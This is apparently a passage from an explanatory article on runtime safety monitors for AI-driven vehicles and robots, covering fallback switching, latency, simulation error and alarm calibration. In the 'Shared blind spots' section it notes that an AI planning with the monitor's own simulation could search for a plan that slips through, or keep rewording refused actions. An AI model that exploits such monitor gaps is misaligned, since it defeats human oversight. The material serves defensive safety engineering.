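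Learned scores carry no guarantee, and some of their errors are dangerous. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that its critic classed "a non-negligible fraction of unsafe actions as safe". *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that such scores often don't correspond to actual probabilities, so a score of 0.1 may not mean a 10% risk.

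A monitor that warns earlier can also miss more failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared a new critic with an older one, SafeFall. On uneven ground, the new critic gave warning about 25 steps before a failure, against 17 for SafeFall, but its rate of missed failures was 6.1%, against 1.3%. The paper favours the new critic, partly to avoid false alarms. For a monitor meant to prevent injuries, eight more steps of warning do not seem to justify the extra misses.

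The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calculates two scores, one for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and one for how uncertain its actions are. When it raises an alarm only if both scores are high, it predicts 91% of failures and gives far fewer false alarms than when one high score is enough. The paper recommends the more sensitive setting where a failure could endanger people.

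Whichever method the monitor uses, its errors should be independent of the AI's. Some AI systems plan with a world model, which predicts how a situation changes after an action. If the monitor uses the same world model, an error that leads the AI to favor a dangerous plan will also lead the monitor to approve it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep the safety check separate. The check is separate in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), where a learned model ranks the possible actions and a model-based check outside the learned system makes the final decision.

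### Switching or correcting

Simplex replaces the AI's action with the fallback's, while a safety filter changes the action only as much as safety requires. The data-centre system described earlier acts as a safety filter when it swaps a proposed setting for the nearest safe one.

A common type of filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe set. For the vehicle, this can be the spare distance h = d − v² / (2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 30 m, h is 30 − 18.75 = 11.25 m. The filter limits how fast h may shrink:

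dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α. If α is 1 per second, h may shrink at no more than 11.25 m/s. At a constant speed of 15 m/s, h would shrink at 15 m/s, so the filter makes the vehicle brake gently, at 1.5 m/s². If the vehicle were still going 15 m/s with 22.5 m left, the filter would make it brake at 4.5 m/s². With α at 2 per second, the filter would not intervene at 30 m but would act later.

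So a filter starts braking earlier and more gently than a switch, which does nothing at 30 m and brakes at full force at 22.5 m. That is easier on passengers and machinery. But the formula is for a filter that adjusts the brakes continuously. A filter that makes a decision only every 0.5 s would need an extra margin.

Hobbs and colleagues associate abrupt back-and-forth changes with switching and say that filters avoid them, while Jäger and colleagues list the same problem as a drawback of filters. They probably have different conditions in mind. A filter's output is smooth if the state changes smoothly, but noisy readings near the edge of the safe set can turn the limit on and off repeatedly.

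Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system is also hard, and sometimes no action satisfies all the limits at once. *Physical AI* therefore lists a fallback among a filter's requirements, for when its calculation fails. Correction also makes sense only for actions that come in degrees, such as braking, and not for all-or-nothing actions such as picking up a test tube.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

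A monitor with a single fallback blocks any action from which that fallback can't recover. If the AI plans to steer around the obstacle at 22.5 m, a monitor whose only fallback is braking will block the plan, even if the next lane is empty. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the range of states in which each does not override the controller. Giving the monitor more fallbacks can widen that range.

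In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that simulates a library of fallbacks at every step and discards those that would break a limit. From the rest, it picks the one that allows the widest range of actions, then changes the proposed action only as much as needed to fit within that range. The library can also include the AI's own controller, so a good plan doesn't fail just because the emergency manoeuvres are clumsy.

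In one set of simulations, a car drove at 10 m/s towards a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on it. The ice cut friction to a quarter, roughly quadrupling the braking distance, and the filter received this information only when the car reached the patch. Across 100 trials, filters that could only brake failed 62–78% of the time, and those with one fixed lane change failed 14–82% of the time. The filter with a library of braking, changing lanes to either side and carrying on as planned had no failures.

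In another test, a hospital robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could. Stopping left it in their way, but the library filter could send it into a side room. That filter succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, while the best filter with a single fallback succeeded in 14. A variant with the same library chose whichever fallback needed the smallest change to the proposed action, and it succeeded only once, because small changes kept the robot on its route until it had no time left to get out of the way.

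Kim and colleagues designed these tests so that changing conditions would make the fixed fallbacks unsuitable, which means the size of the advantage isn't typical. In a drone simulation, a single fallback succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. Their general method also doesn't provide the permanent safety of Black-Box Simplex. It checks only that a fallback works for the next few seconds (3 s on the road and 7.2 s in the hospital), so the vehicle could still end up somewhere with no way out.

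Jäger and colleagues still use proofs. They calculate in advance the states from which each fallback is certain to recover, and the monitor looks these up while the system runs. They tested two fallbacks on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path, and created emergencies by reversing the main controller's steering. The slower fallback could recover from more states, but the faster one usually returned to the path sooner.

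In a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m, even though the monitor predicted only 0.05 s ahead. On the real robot, which didn't match the equations exactly, it strayed up to 11.44 m with the same setting. When the monitor predicted 0.5 s ahead, there were no violations in 86 interventions with either fallback alone, but three in 43 with both available. All three happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. At 0.75 s, there were no violations in any setup.

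The researchers then let a neural network drive the robot along a city route, with both fallbacks available and the monitor looking 0.6 s ahead. In three runs, the monitor intervened three times and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

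## How much time does the monitor have?

The monitor in the vehicle example responded instantly. Real monitors have latency, a delay between an event and the monitor's response, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. Suppose the steps take this long:

1. The sensor takes a reading (0.05 s).
2. The reading travels to the monitor (0.02 s).
3. Software updates the state of the simulation (0.01 s).
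4. The simulation runs the proposed action forward (0.10 s).
5. The monitor compares the result with the safety specification and decides (0.02 s).
6. The brakes respond (0.10 s).

The total is 0.3 s, which must be less than the time left until the fallback can no longer prevent the harm. Braking from 15 m/s takes 2.5 s and 18.75 m, so the brakes must start working while the obstacle is at least 18.75 m away.

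The vehicle travels 4.5 m in the 0.3 s before it starts braking, so it now needs 23.25 m to stop. The monitor in the example let the vehicle continue at 30 m and refused at 22.5 m, which is now too late. The vehicle starts braking with 18 m left and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. At 22.5 m, it had 3.75 m more than its braking distance, which it covers in 0.25 s, so the response was 0.05 s too slow.

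The monitor can avoid this crash without getting any faster if its check includes the delay. If the vehicle is 30 m from the obstacle and continues for one more decision, it will travel 7.5 m during that decision, 4.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking. The total is 30.75 m, which is more than the distance available, so the monitor blocks the first action and the vehicle stops 6.75 m short of the obstacle. The monitor therefore has to intervene earlier. It also has to predict further ahead, because the vehicle would take 0.5 + 0.3 + 2.5 = 3.3 s to stop from the start of the action.

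Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a general formula for the stopping distance:

d = vτ + v² / (2a) + m

Here τ is the latency and m is a safety margin. Or's example is a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, has a latency of 0.25 s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. It needs 0.95 m of clear space, so the monitor should refuse if the robot can rely on only 0.8 m. Without the latency term, the formula would give 0.65 m and the monitor would let the robot go ahead.

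### Why the average delay is misleading

Suppose 99 checks out of 100 have a total delay of 0.2 s and the other has a delay of 0.6 s. The average is 0.204 s, which is within the 0.25 s available at 22.5 m. But if the slow check is the one at 22.5 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s. With two checks a second, a slow one occurs about every 50 s. Most slow checks do no damage because most actions are harmless, but a slow check on a harmful action can keep the monitor from stopping it in time.

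Checks may also be more likely to run slowly when they matter most. Gruber and Althoff point out in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that the computation needed varies a lot with the number of other road users. A monitor that is fast enough on an empty road could be too slow at a busy junction.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) measured their monitor's average and maximum times on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor calculates a reachable set that covers everywhere the car could be during the next second if it kept to the proposed action. If the set touches a wall, a cone or the predicted path of another car, a simple collision-avoiding controller takes over. The car makes a decision every 50 ms, and the monitor has 25 ms of that for its check.

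On the car's own computer, a Jetson TX2, a check took 9.4 ms on average when the car drove at 1 m/s. The longest check in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 ms, and 0.03% of checks exceeded the 25 ms limit. On a laptop that ran simulated races at the same speed, checks averaged 14.9 ms, but 2.83% exceeded the limit, or about one every two seconds. Musau and colleagues used ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program gets to run, and they required each check to finish once it had started. They note that the longest time they observed isn't necessarily the longest possible, which would be very hard to work out for such a system.

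The monitor had weaknesses besides timing. When a neural network steered the simulated car, the monitor reduced the number of runs with collisions from 41 of 60 to 12 of 60. But with a different controller, at the lowest speed and with two cars on the track, collisions rose from none in 10 runs without the monitor to 10 in 10 with it. The researchers had not proved that their fallback was safe. They later eliminated collisions by looking much further ahead, but then the fallback was in control far more of the time.

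A timer can deal with slow checks. In Black-Box Simplex, a check that takes too long counts as failed, and the system follows its stored escape plan. Engineers then don't need to know the longest time the simulation could take, as long as the timer is punctual and the plan is still safe when time runs out. The system will reject some harmless actions only because their checks ran late, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

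### How fast are existing monitors?

A full-size car needs a longer horizon than a model car because it takes longer to stop. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for checking driving plans in city traffic. The method's horizon is three to six seconds, according to the Technical University of Munich's article *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. The software works out every movement that other road users could make within the traffic rules. The car may follow a plan only if the plan is free of foreseeable collisions and the software has also found an emergency manoeuvre.

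In related road tests with a BMW 7 Series, the emergency plans covered the next 5 s. On the car's Intel i7-6900K processor, slowed to 1.2 GHz, a check took 13 ms for a stationary obstacle, 26 ms for a car cutting in and 23 ms for a pedestrian stepping onto the road. On recordings of a person driving through busy traffic near Munich, checks averaged about 36 ms (20 ms to predict the other traffic and 16 ms to plan the emergency manoeuvre). These figures don't show how long the slowest checks took. Still, the software allowed 0.3 s for the car to react when braking, about eight times as long as the average check, so a faster simulation would have saved very little time.

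A monitor for a surgical robot has much less time. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a monitor built for RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon controls from a console. The robot's software sends the motors a new command every millisecond. The monitor simulates each command before the motors carry it out, and stops the robot if the instrument's tip would jump by more than 1 mm within 1–2 ms, a limit based on advice from surgeons.

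With a simple calculation method, one simulated step took 0.011 ms on average, about 1% of the control cycle. A more elaborate method took 0.032 ms and was no more accurate overall. To save time, the team modelled only three of the arm's seven joints, the ones that mostly determine where the tip is. The simulation ran only one control cycle ahead, which helps explain the speed.

The monitored commands came from recorded human movements and from software that deliberately corrupted them, so no AI was involved. In 1,361 simulated runs with corrupted motor commands, the monitor caught 99.8% of the dangerous cases, compared with 81.0% for the robot's built-in checks. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 11.8% compared with 4.6%, which is a drawback when an alarm can halt an operation. The monitor had more than a millisecond to catch small errors, because the robot's controller kept correcting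 them and they had no effect unless they lasted longer than 64 ms.

More recent monitors can use a learned world model to handle camera images, which takes longer. *Foresight* (2026) describes one that uses images and proposed actions to predict whether a robot arm will fail its task. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, each check takes 182.8 ms: 122.5 ms to encode the images, 60.2 ms to predict the effect of the actions, and less than 0.1 ms to judge the result. The monitor runs once per batch of actions, which in one setup is every 16 control steps, so a check can take longer than a single step.

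The time for a check barely varied over 100 repeated runs. A neural network like this does much the same amount of calculation whatever is in the picture, so a crowded scene shouldn't slow it down. So although this check takes longer than the traffic checks, its latency is easier to plan for.

### Holding an action or checking it while it runs

A monitor can hold each action until the check is finished, or let the action begin and check it in parallel. Holding works well if little changes during the wait. If a check on a bank transfer takes two seconds, the money leaves two seconds later. Parallel checking avoids that delay, but the money may be gone before the monitor finds anything wrong.

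A moving vehicle continues at the same speed until it receives a different command, so holding a command to continue doesn't stop it. Holding an emergency braking command can even cause the harm, because the vehicle would travel another 1.5 m during the 0.1 s that the monitor's simulation takes. The fallback therefore has to be exempt from the wait, which is sensible only if someone has proved the fallback safe or the monitor has already checked it, as in Black-Box Simplex.

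Another option is to carry out one batch of actions while preparing the next. The robot controller in *RynnWorld-4D* (2026) works this way. Its world model takes about 1.1 s on an Nvidia RTX 5090 to predict what will happen and produce ten actions, while the robot carries out the previous ten. This gives about nine actions a second, but by the end of a batch the robot is acting on an observation that is about 2 s old. A monitor that checked one batch while the previous one ran would also be working from old observations.

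The simulation should therefore start from where the system will be when the action takes effect. In the vehicle example, that is 4.5 m closer to the obstacle than in the latest reading. *DiffWAM* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes a similar precaution for drones. The software prepares new movements during flight and records, for each one, when it made the observation and what state the drone is expected to be in when it starts the movement.

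Large AI models that direct robots respond slowly, so there is often plenty of time to check their decisions. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), robots directed by frontier models go several seconds to forty seconds between decisions. In one box-packing run in *RoboMATCH* (2026), the model took 28.07 s per response on average, while each evaluation by the monitor took 0.277 s. Waiting for one evaluation before acting on each response would have slowed the robot by about 1%.

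That is fine as long as the boxes stay where they are. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that more deliberation, though helpful in a static environment, hurts when things are moving. If someone reaches into the box, the robot can't wait 28 s for a new decision, and a check made before the hand appeared is no use. Something faster has to watch the robot between decisions.

### Commit points and rollback

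The commit point of an action is the moment after which nobody can call it off. An email reaches it when the message leaves the server, and a dose from an insulin pump reaches it when the insulin enters the body. A vehicle heading for an obstacle passes its commit point without any new command, by getting too close to stop.

The check should come as close to this point as possible, because things can change after the check. RAVEN II's built-in checks examine each motor command before it leaves the control software, so they can't detect changes made to the command on its way to the motors. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend checking just before the motors carry out the command. The last computer before the motors is an 8-bit microcontroller with 128 KB of memory, which might not be powerful enough to run the simulation, so they suggest adding dedicated hardware.

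Some actions can still be reversed after the commit point, which gives the monitor more time. A rollback reverses an action by restoring a saved earlier state. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder and the system moves it to a recycle bin. The monitor can then finish its check after the deletion, as long as it does so before somebody needs the files or the bin is emptied, which could be days later. The rollback must also keep any changes that other people have made since the deletion, or it will cause more damage.

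A rollback doesn't bring back a payment, as with the sandbox copies described earlier. A bank may return the money, but that is a new transaction and depends on the bank. A sent message is even harder to undo, because a correction can't make the recipient forget it. Since these actions are hard to undo but can easily be held, they should be checked before they are carried out.

Staged execution is useful when an action is large or partly irreversible. An agent that wants to change the prices of 10,000 products can change ten, let the monitor check the results, and then change the rest. A robot can move its gripper above a glass vial and pause for a check before gripping it. Each pause adds a commit point where the monitor can intervene, and lets it observe the first stage's actual effects. Some email programs create a pause by waiting a few seconds after the user presses "send".

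Staging doesn't help if the first stage does the harm, for example if the first of a thousand emails contains a confidential file. It can also make things worse if stopping halfway is dangerous, for example if a car stops for a check in the middle of a railway crossing.

### From milliseconds to half an hour

The time available depends mostly on how quickly the monitored system can go wrong. The times below are rough and come from different kinds of deadline, but the longest is more than a million times as long as the shortest.

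| Action | Time for the monitor | Can the action wait? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command in a surgical robot | Less than 1 ms | Hardly | Not if it injures the patient |
| Steering command in a model racing car | 25 ms | No | No |
| Continuing at 15 m/s, 22.5 m from an obstacle | 0.25 s for the whole response | No | No |
| New settings for data-centre cooling | Minutes | Usually | Usually, before anything overheats |
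| Insulin dose | Up to about half an hour | For a while | No |
| Email from a software agent | As long as the user will wait | Yes | No |

Insulin pumps that predict low blood sugar commonly do so about 30 minutes ahead. Blood sugar changes slowly compared with the position of a car, so it hardly matters whether the calculation takes a millisecond or a second. Delays in the sensor reading and in the insulin's effect matter more. The sensor usually sits under the skin, where the sugar level lags several minutes behind the level in the blood. Insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it, so stopping the pump doesn't stop the effect of earlier doses. The warning therefore has to come well before blood sugar is low.

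A long horizon also leaves more time for surprises. A surgical robot's arm can't do much in one millisecond beyond what its motors make it do, but someone with diabetes may eat a meal or go for a run within half an hour.

If a person has to respond to the alert, their reaction time has to fit within the time available to intercept the harm. In the faster settings in the table, reacting would take at least that long.

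### Making the check faster

The obvious way to save time is to use a simpler model, but it should err toward false alarms rather than missed harm. The Munich software uses simplified road users that can move more freely than real ones. According to TUM, the positions they can reach include all those expected of real road users. The car may therefore brake unnecessarily, but the software shouldn't miss a collision with anyone who moves as expected.

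Surrogate models, such as those that keep the PUR-1 reactor's twin on schedule, lack this built-in caution and can err in either direction. Musau and colleagues describe earlier work that used machine learning to approximate reachable sets and cut computing time by four orders of magnitude. However, its guarantees were only statistical, so a monitor using this method might occasionally approve an action that it would have refused after a full calculation.

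A rough prediction that arrives in time is more useful to a monitor than an excellent one that arrives too late. *Kairos* (2026) makes this point about world models for robots, where a slow model may preserve a lot of visual detail and still miss the deadline for the action. Most of that detail is irrelevant to safety. To keep a robot arm away from someone's hand, a monitor has to predict where the hand will be, but it doesn't need the pattern on the sleeve.

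Precomputation means doing the work before the system starts. The delivery robot in the study by Jäger and colleagues looked up the states from which its fallbacks could recover, which is much quicker than calculating them on the move. The controller's work can also be done in advance. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions robots whose skills are written beforehand, so they don't need the slow model while they work. But stored results can be wrong when conditions differ from those assumed, so relying on braking distances for dry roads would be dangerous on ice.

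Layered checking runs a quick check first and slower ones only where needed. In the vehicle example, a single formula shows that the next action is safe whenever the obstacle is more than 30.75 m away. The monitor needs a detailed simulation only for closer obstacles, perhaps to find out whether there is room to steer around them. The quick check must be cautious, because the actions it approves are not checked again.

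Gruber and Althoff propose a version of this called anytime verification, in which a coarse model gives a quick, conservative answer and the software refines it while time remains. The racing car's monitor does the same. It first divides the next second into ten steps, then halves the steps and recalculates. Each round takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and the monitor stops when it estimates that another won't fit in the time left. The reachable set starts too large and shrinks with each round, so stopping early can cause a needless intervention but not a missed collision, as long as the model is right.

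Running the monitor on the device itself removes the trip across a network. In the vehicle example this would save only 0.02 s on a normal day, but it would save much more when the connection is poor or fails. But the device then has to run the monitor on whatever hardware it can carry. *Foresight*'s 182.8 ms is the time on a data-centre processor and doesn't include sending images to it. A robot with a smaller chip would probably need longer for the same check. One possible solution is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* suggests it for the models that direct robots, and it could work for monitors too, although the small model may be less accurate.

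## How accurate must the simulation be?

Making a simulation faster usually makes it less accurate, so the designers of a monitor have to decide how much error they can accept. The simulation has to be accurate enough for the monitor to decide correctly whether to allow an action. An error of 5 m in the position of the nearest obstacle makes no difference if the obstacle is 200 m away, but it could lead to a crash if the vehicle would stop only 1 m short of the obstacle.

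The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) recommends fidelity that is "fit for purpose". Designers should weigh the accuracy they need for the quantities of interest against cost and available computing power. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough for some verdicts but not others. VERID's simulation of the workbench, for example, is good enough to catch a command to draw from an empty well but not to predict a concentration.

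A simulation's average error is a poor guide to whether its verdicts will be right. Suppose two simulations predict how much room a vehicle will have left when it stops. The first always predicts 1 m too little. The second is usually within 0.3 m, but it errs in both directions. The first has the larger average error but never approves a crash. The second will occasionally approve one when the vehicle has slightly too little room to stop.

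### How errors grow

A small error at the start of a prediction can become a large one by the end. Engineers can put a ceiling on it:

e(h) ≤ exp(Lh)·e0 + (d/L)(exp(Lh) − 1)

- **e(h)** is the gap between the predicted state and the real one after h seconds, where h is the horizon.
- **e0** is the gap at the start, for example because a sensor reading was noisy or late.
- **d** is the fastest rate at which the model itself adds error. It is how quickly prediction and reality could separate if both started in the same state and the same action followed.
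- **L** is the rate at which an existing gap can feed on itself. If L is 1 per second, a gap of 1 m can widen by up to 1 m/s even if the model is perfect.

Together, the two sources of growth widen the gap at a rate of at most L·e + d. Solving for the gap when it always widens at this maximum rate gives the bound. The bound's first term is the starting error after amplification, and its second is all the error the model has added since.

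With L = 1 per second, e0 = 0.1 m and d = 0.05 m/s, the error bound is 0.36 m at one second and 2.96 m at three, about eight times as large. Halving the starting error would lower the three-second bound to 1.96 m, and halving d would lower it to 2.49 m. Predicting only two seconds ahead would reduce the bound further, to 1.06 m. But designers can't choose the horizon freely, because the monitor has to predict far enough ahead to cover the whole fallback, which means 3.3 s for the vehicle in the earlier example.

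A monitor can use the bound by approving an action only if the predicted clearance is larger than the possible error. With these numbers, the monitor would approve a plan that passes 4 m from an obstacle after three seconds but reject one that passes 2 m away, even though the simulation shows no collision.

The real error may stay far below this upper bound, depending on the system. The temperature of a server hall tends to settle, so two slightly different starting temperatures may end up closer together, whereas a tiny difference in timing can decide whether two cars collide at a junction. Errors also build up over many steps in language-based world models, which predict things like the next web page.

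The weak point is that engineers have to know d in advance. A burst tyre can push the vehicle off its predicted path much faster than any d chosen for normal driving. Hobbs and colleagues note that, in general, a safety guarantee based on a model is invalid once the real system deviates significantly from that model.

### Weaker brakes than expected

The vehicle example has so far assumed that the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s². After accounting for its 0.3 s delay, the monitor blocked the decision to continue at 30 m from the obstacle. At 15 m/s, the vehicle covers 4.5 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 25.5 m. Stopping in that distance requires an actual deceleration of at least 15² / (2 × 25.5) = 4.41 m/s². If a wet road or worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s.

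Even this much tolerance is partly luck. If the check had happened at 30.75 m instead of 30 m, the monitor would have let the vehicle continue for another half second. The brakes would then have started working 18.75 m from the obstacle, where the vehicle needs the full 6 m/s² to stop in time. If it braked at only 5 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 6.1 m/s.

A safety margin removes the dependence on luck. The simplest way to add one is to have the monitor assume weaker brakes than the vehicle probably has, but it then refuses more harmless actions. Suppose the vehicle approaches an obstacle 100 times and would always turn away before reaching it. The last check before each turn happens at distances spread evenly between 20 m and 60 m from the obstacle.

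| Braking the monitor assumes | It refuses to continue if the obstacle is closer than | Needless refusals in 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 30.75 m | 27 |
| 5 m/s² | 34.5 m | 36 |
| 4 m/s² | 40.1 m | 50 |
| 3 m/s² | 49.5 m | 74 |

A crude simulation can be as safe as an accurate one if the margin covers its error, but it will be more annoying to use, and people may be tempted to turn it off. A live simulation can reduce this problem by estimating braking from recent data, so that the monitor assumes 4 m/s² on wet days and 6 m/s² on dry ones. This only works if the estimate is good, so the monitor should use the cautious value whenever the estimate is in doubt.

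### Calibrating an alarm

Engineers can calculate a margin for brakes because they have a formula for stopping. They have no such formula for a learned risk score. Split conformal prediction is a way to choose the alarm threshold from past data instead:

1. Engineers collect n safe runs that played no part in training the risk score. (The "split" is between these runs and the training data.)
2. They give each run a single score, such as the highest risk that the monitor calculated at any moment during the run.
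3. They choose α, the rate of false alarms they will accept, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. They set the threshold at the ceil((n + 1)(1 − α))-th smallest score, where "ceil" means rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm if a new run's score goes above it.

With 99 safe runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new safe run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This holds even if the score is poor or the simulation behind it is inaccurate. DreamGuard, a guardrail for software agents, uses conformal thresholds for its alarms.

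The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate will be between roughly 3% and 7% about two times in three. Lower rates need more data. For a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 runs, the method needs at least 999 safe runs.

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs will raise about 50 false alarms for every harmful run.

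The method also limits only false alarms. A score that assigned random numbers would still meet the false-alarm target, but it would miss about 95% of harmful runs. To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on harmful runs as well. With 99 of those, they could set the threshold at the fifth smallest score, and the monitor would miss about 5%. But hardly anyone has data from 99 real crashes, and using simulated crashes again depends on whether the simulation is right. If the two thresholds conflict, the score isn't good enough to meet both targets.

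The guarantee fails when conditions change, because a new run is then no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the 99 runs took place on dry roads. In winter, safe runs may score higher because the vehicle slides a little, and the false-alarm rate could rise to 30%. A missed alarm is worse, and can happen if the simulation still assumes dry roads and gives a low score to a run that is heading for a crash. Runs from a single afternoon cause a similar problem, because they resemble each other more than they resemble next month's runs. A new version of the AI also causes this problem, because it may take the vehicle into situations that the old version avoided.

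### Noticing that the simulation no longer fits

Engineers traditionally validate a model before they use it. The National Academies define validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. They explain that validating a digital twin once isn't enough, because the real system changes with use, people replace sensors and add sources of data, and the twin keeps updating its own models. Validation therefore has to continue during operation, and each prediction should come with a level of confidence.

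The basic check is to save a prediction, wait, and compare it with what happened. The reactor twin at PUR-1 does this for each new reading. But a monitor that relies on predictions three seconds ahead has to test predictions that far ahead, because an error too small to notice after one step can be large after thirty.

Averaging is the easiest way to find small errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose a vehicle's predicted position is typically off by 0.5 m at random, and worn brakes add another 0.2 m in one direction. Nobody would notice the 0.2 m in a single comparison of predicted and actual position. Over 100 independent comparisons, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.05 m, so the 0.2 m stands out.

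Ordinary operation may never test the simulation's most important predictions. A careful driver brakes at perhaps 2 m/s², which the vehicle can do on a wet road as well as a dry one. The simulation can therefore be right about gentle braking thousands of times and still be wrong about whether the vehicle can reach 6 m/s² in an emergency. The National Academies list validating models outside the conditions they have already met as an area that needs research. Engineers can test hard braking on an empty road, but they have no equally simple test for how a crowd will react to an accident.

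When the monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so a monitor that blocks too much may go unnoticed. Engineers can partly make up for this by recording blocked actions and later running them through a slower, more detailed simulation.

If the simulation stops matching real conditions, the monitor shouldn't keep approving actions on the strength of it. Zheng and colleagues want every learned component to come with a written statement of its assumptions, such as the quality of the sensors and the range of conditions. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a guess. Such a report means that the simulation's approval isn't worth much, not that the proposed action is dangerous. The monitor can then widen its margin, slow the vehicle down or switch to the fallback. It should first check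 that the fallback doesn't rely on the same failed assumption, as braking would if the simulation had assumed good grip and the road was icy.

The other response is to update the simulation, but an update can make it less accurate. For example, if a faulty speed sensor causes the mismatch, software might wrongly adjust the simulated brakes. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends validation during operation to determine when the model needs an update and to verify that each update has preserved or improved the twin's reliability. An update can also change the risk scores, so engineers have to recalibrate the alarm threshold.

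Much of this is still a plan. In 2023 the National Academies wanted researchers to establish how far such checks could run automatically while a twin is in use. *Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) of Digital Twins* (2025) still called for new ways to detect a deteriorating model without interrupting its work, and the 2026 review found that earlier reviews offered little evidence on how to do it. Research has concentrated more on whether a twin simulates and predicts behaviour correctly. Two thirds of the papers covered in *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), a review of twins that combine several smaller ones, addressed that question, and one third emphasised keeping the twin aligned with the real system.

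Medicine has a similar gap in evidence. The best way to test a digital twin of a patient's heart is to compare its predictions with what later happens to the patient, but *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) describes such studies as comparatively rare. A twin that matches old data well may still predict badly, so designers who lack such evidence for their own simulation should probably choose a generous margin.

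### Shared blind spots

A monitor can be accurate on average and still fail in the same cases as the AI. Suppose the AI proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If these failures are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 decisions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) uses the same calculation for redundant components and states that it requires the failures to be independent.

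Now suppose engineers trained the AI and the simulation on the same recordings, which contain no snow. If half of the AI's harmful proposals happen in snow, and the simulation misses all of those, a harmful action gets through about once in 2,000 decisions. That is 50 times as often as before, although the AI goes wrong at the same rate. Testing on more recordings from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because those recordings would contain no snow either.

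Errors in the simulation also matter more when an AI searches through many plans. Suppose the simulation has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each of ten equally dangerous plans. If the AI proposes only one, the monitor will probably catch it, but if the AI can try all ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. An AI that plans with the monitor's own simulation could do this search internally and propose only the plan that passes, without intending to deceive. For the same reason, a software agent should not get unlimited attempts to reword a refused action.

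Building the monitor differently from the AI makes the two less likely to fail together, but it doesn't guarantee that their failures are independent. If the AI uses a camera and the monitor uses radar, fog could impair only the camera, while heavy rain could impair both. Engineers can measure the overlap by checking how often the monitor misses the AI's actual mistakes, rather than mistakes invented for a test.

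### Can a simulation support a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a monitor that usually works. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that it will meet a safety specification. They argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. They want AI safety to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of how bridges bear loads has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

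In the proposal, a verifier checks the AI's output or the whole system against a world model and a safety specification. The strongest result would be a proof that nothing the AI does can break the specification. An upper limit on the probability of harm also meets the definition, as does an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing. The proof behind Black-Box Simplex is a small example of this approach, since it also holds only relative to a model.

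The world model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification, though it can leave out others, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can look inside, which seems to describe the world model in *Foresight*. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, a formal proof shows that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 replaces the model with a requirement that the specification hold in every possible world.

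#### A bound on the probability of harm

Nobody knows for certain which model of the world is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest keeping many candidate models, which they call theories, and listening to the most pessimistic one that is still credible. Each theory starts with a weight, and the weight rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. For a proposed action, each theory also gives a probability of harm. Here is an invented case with three theories:

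| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 40% |

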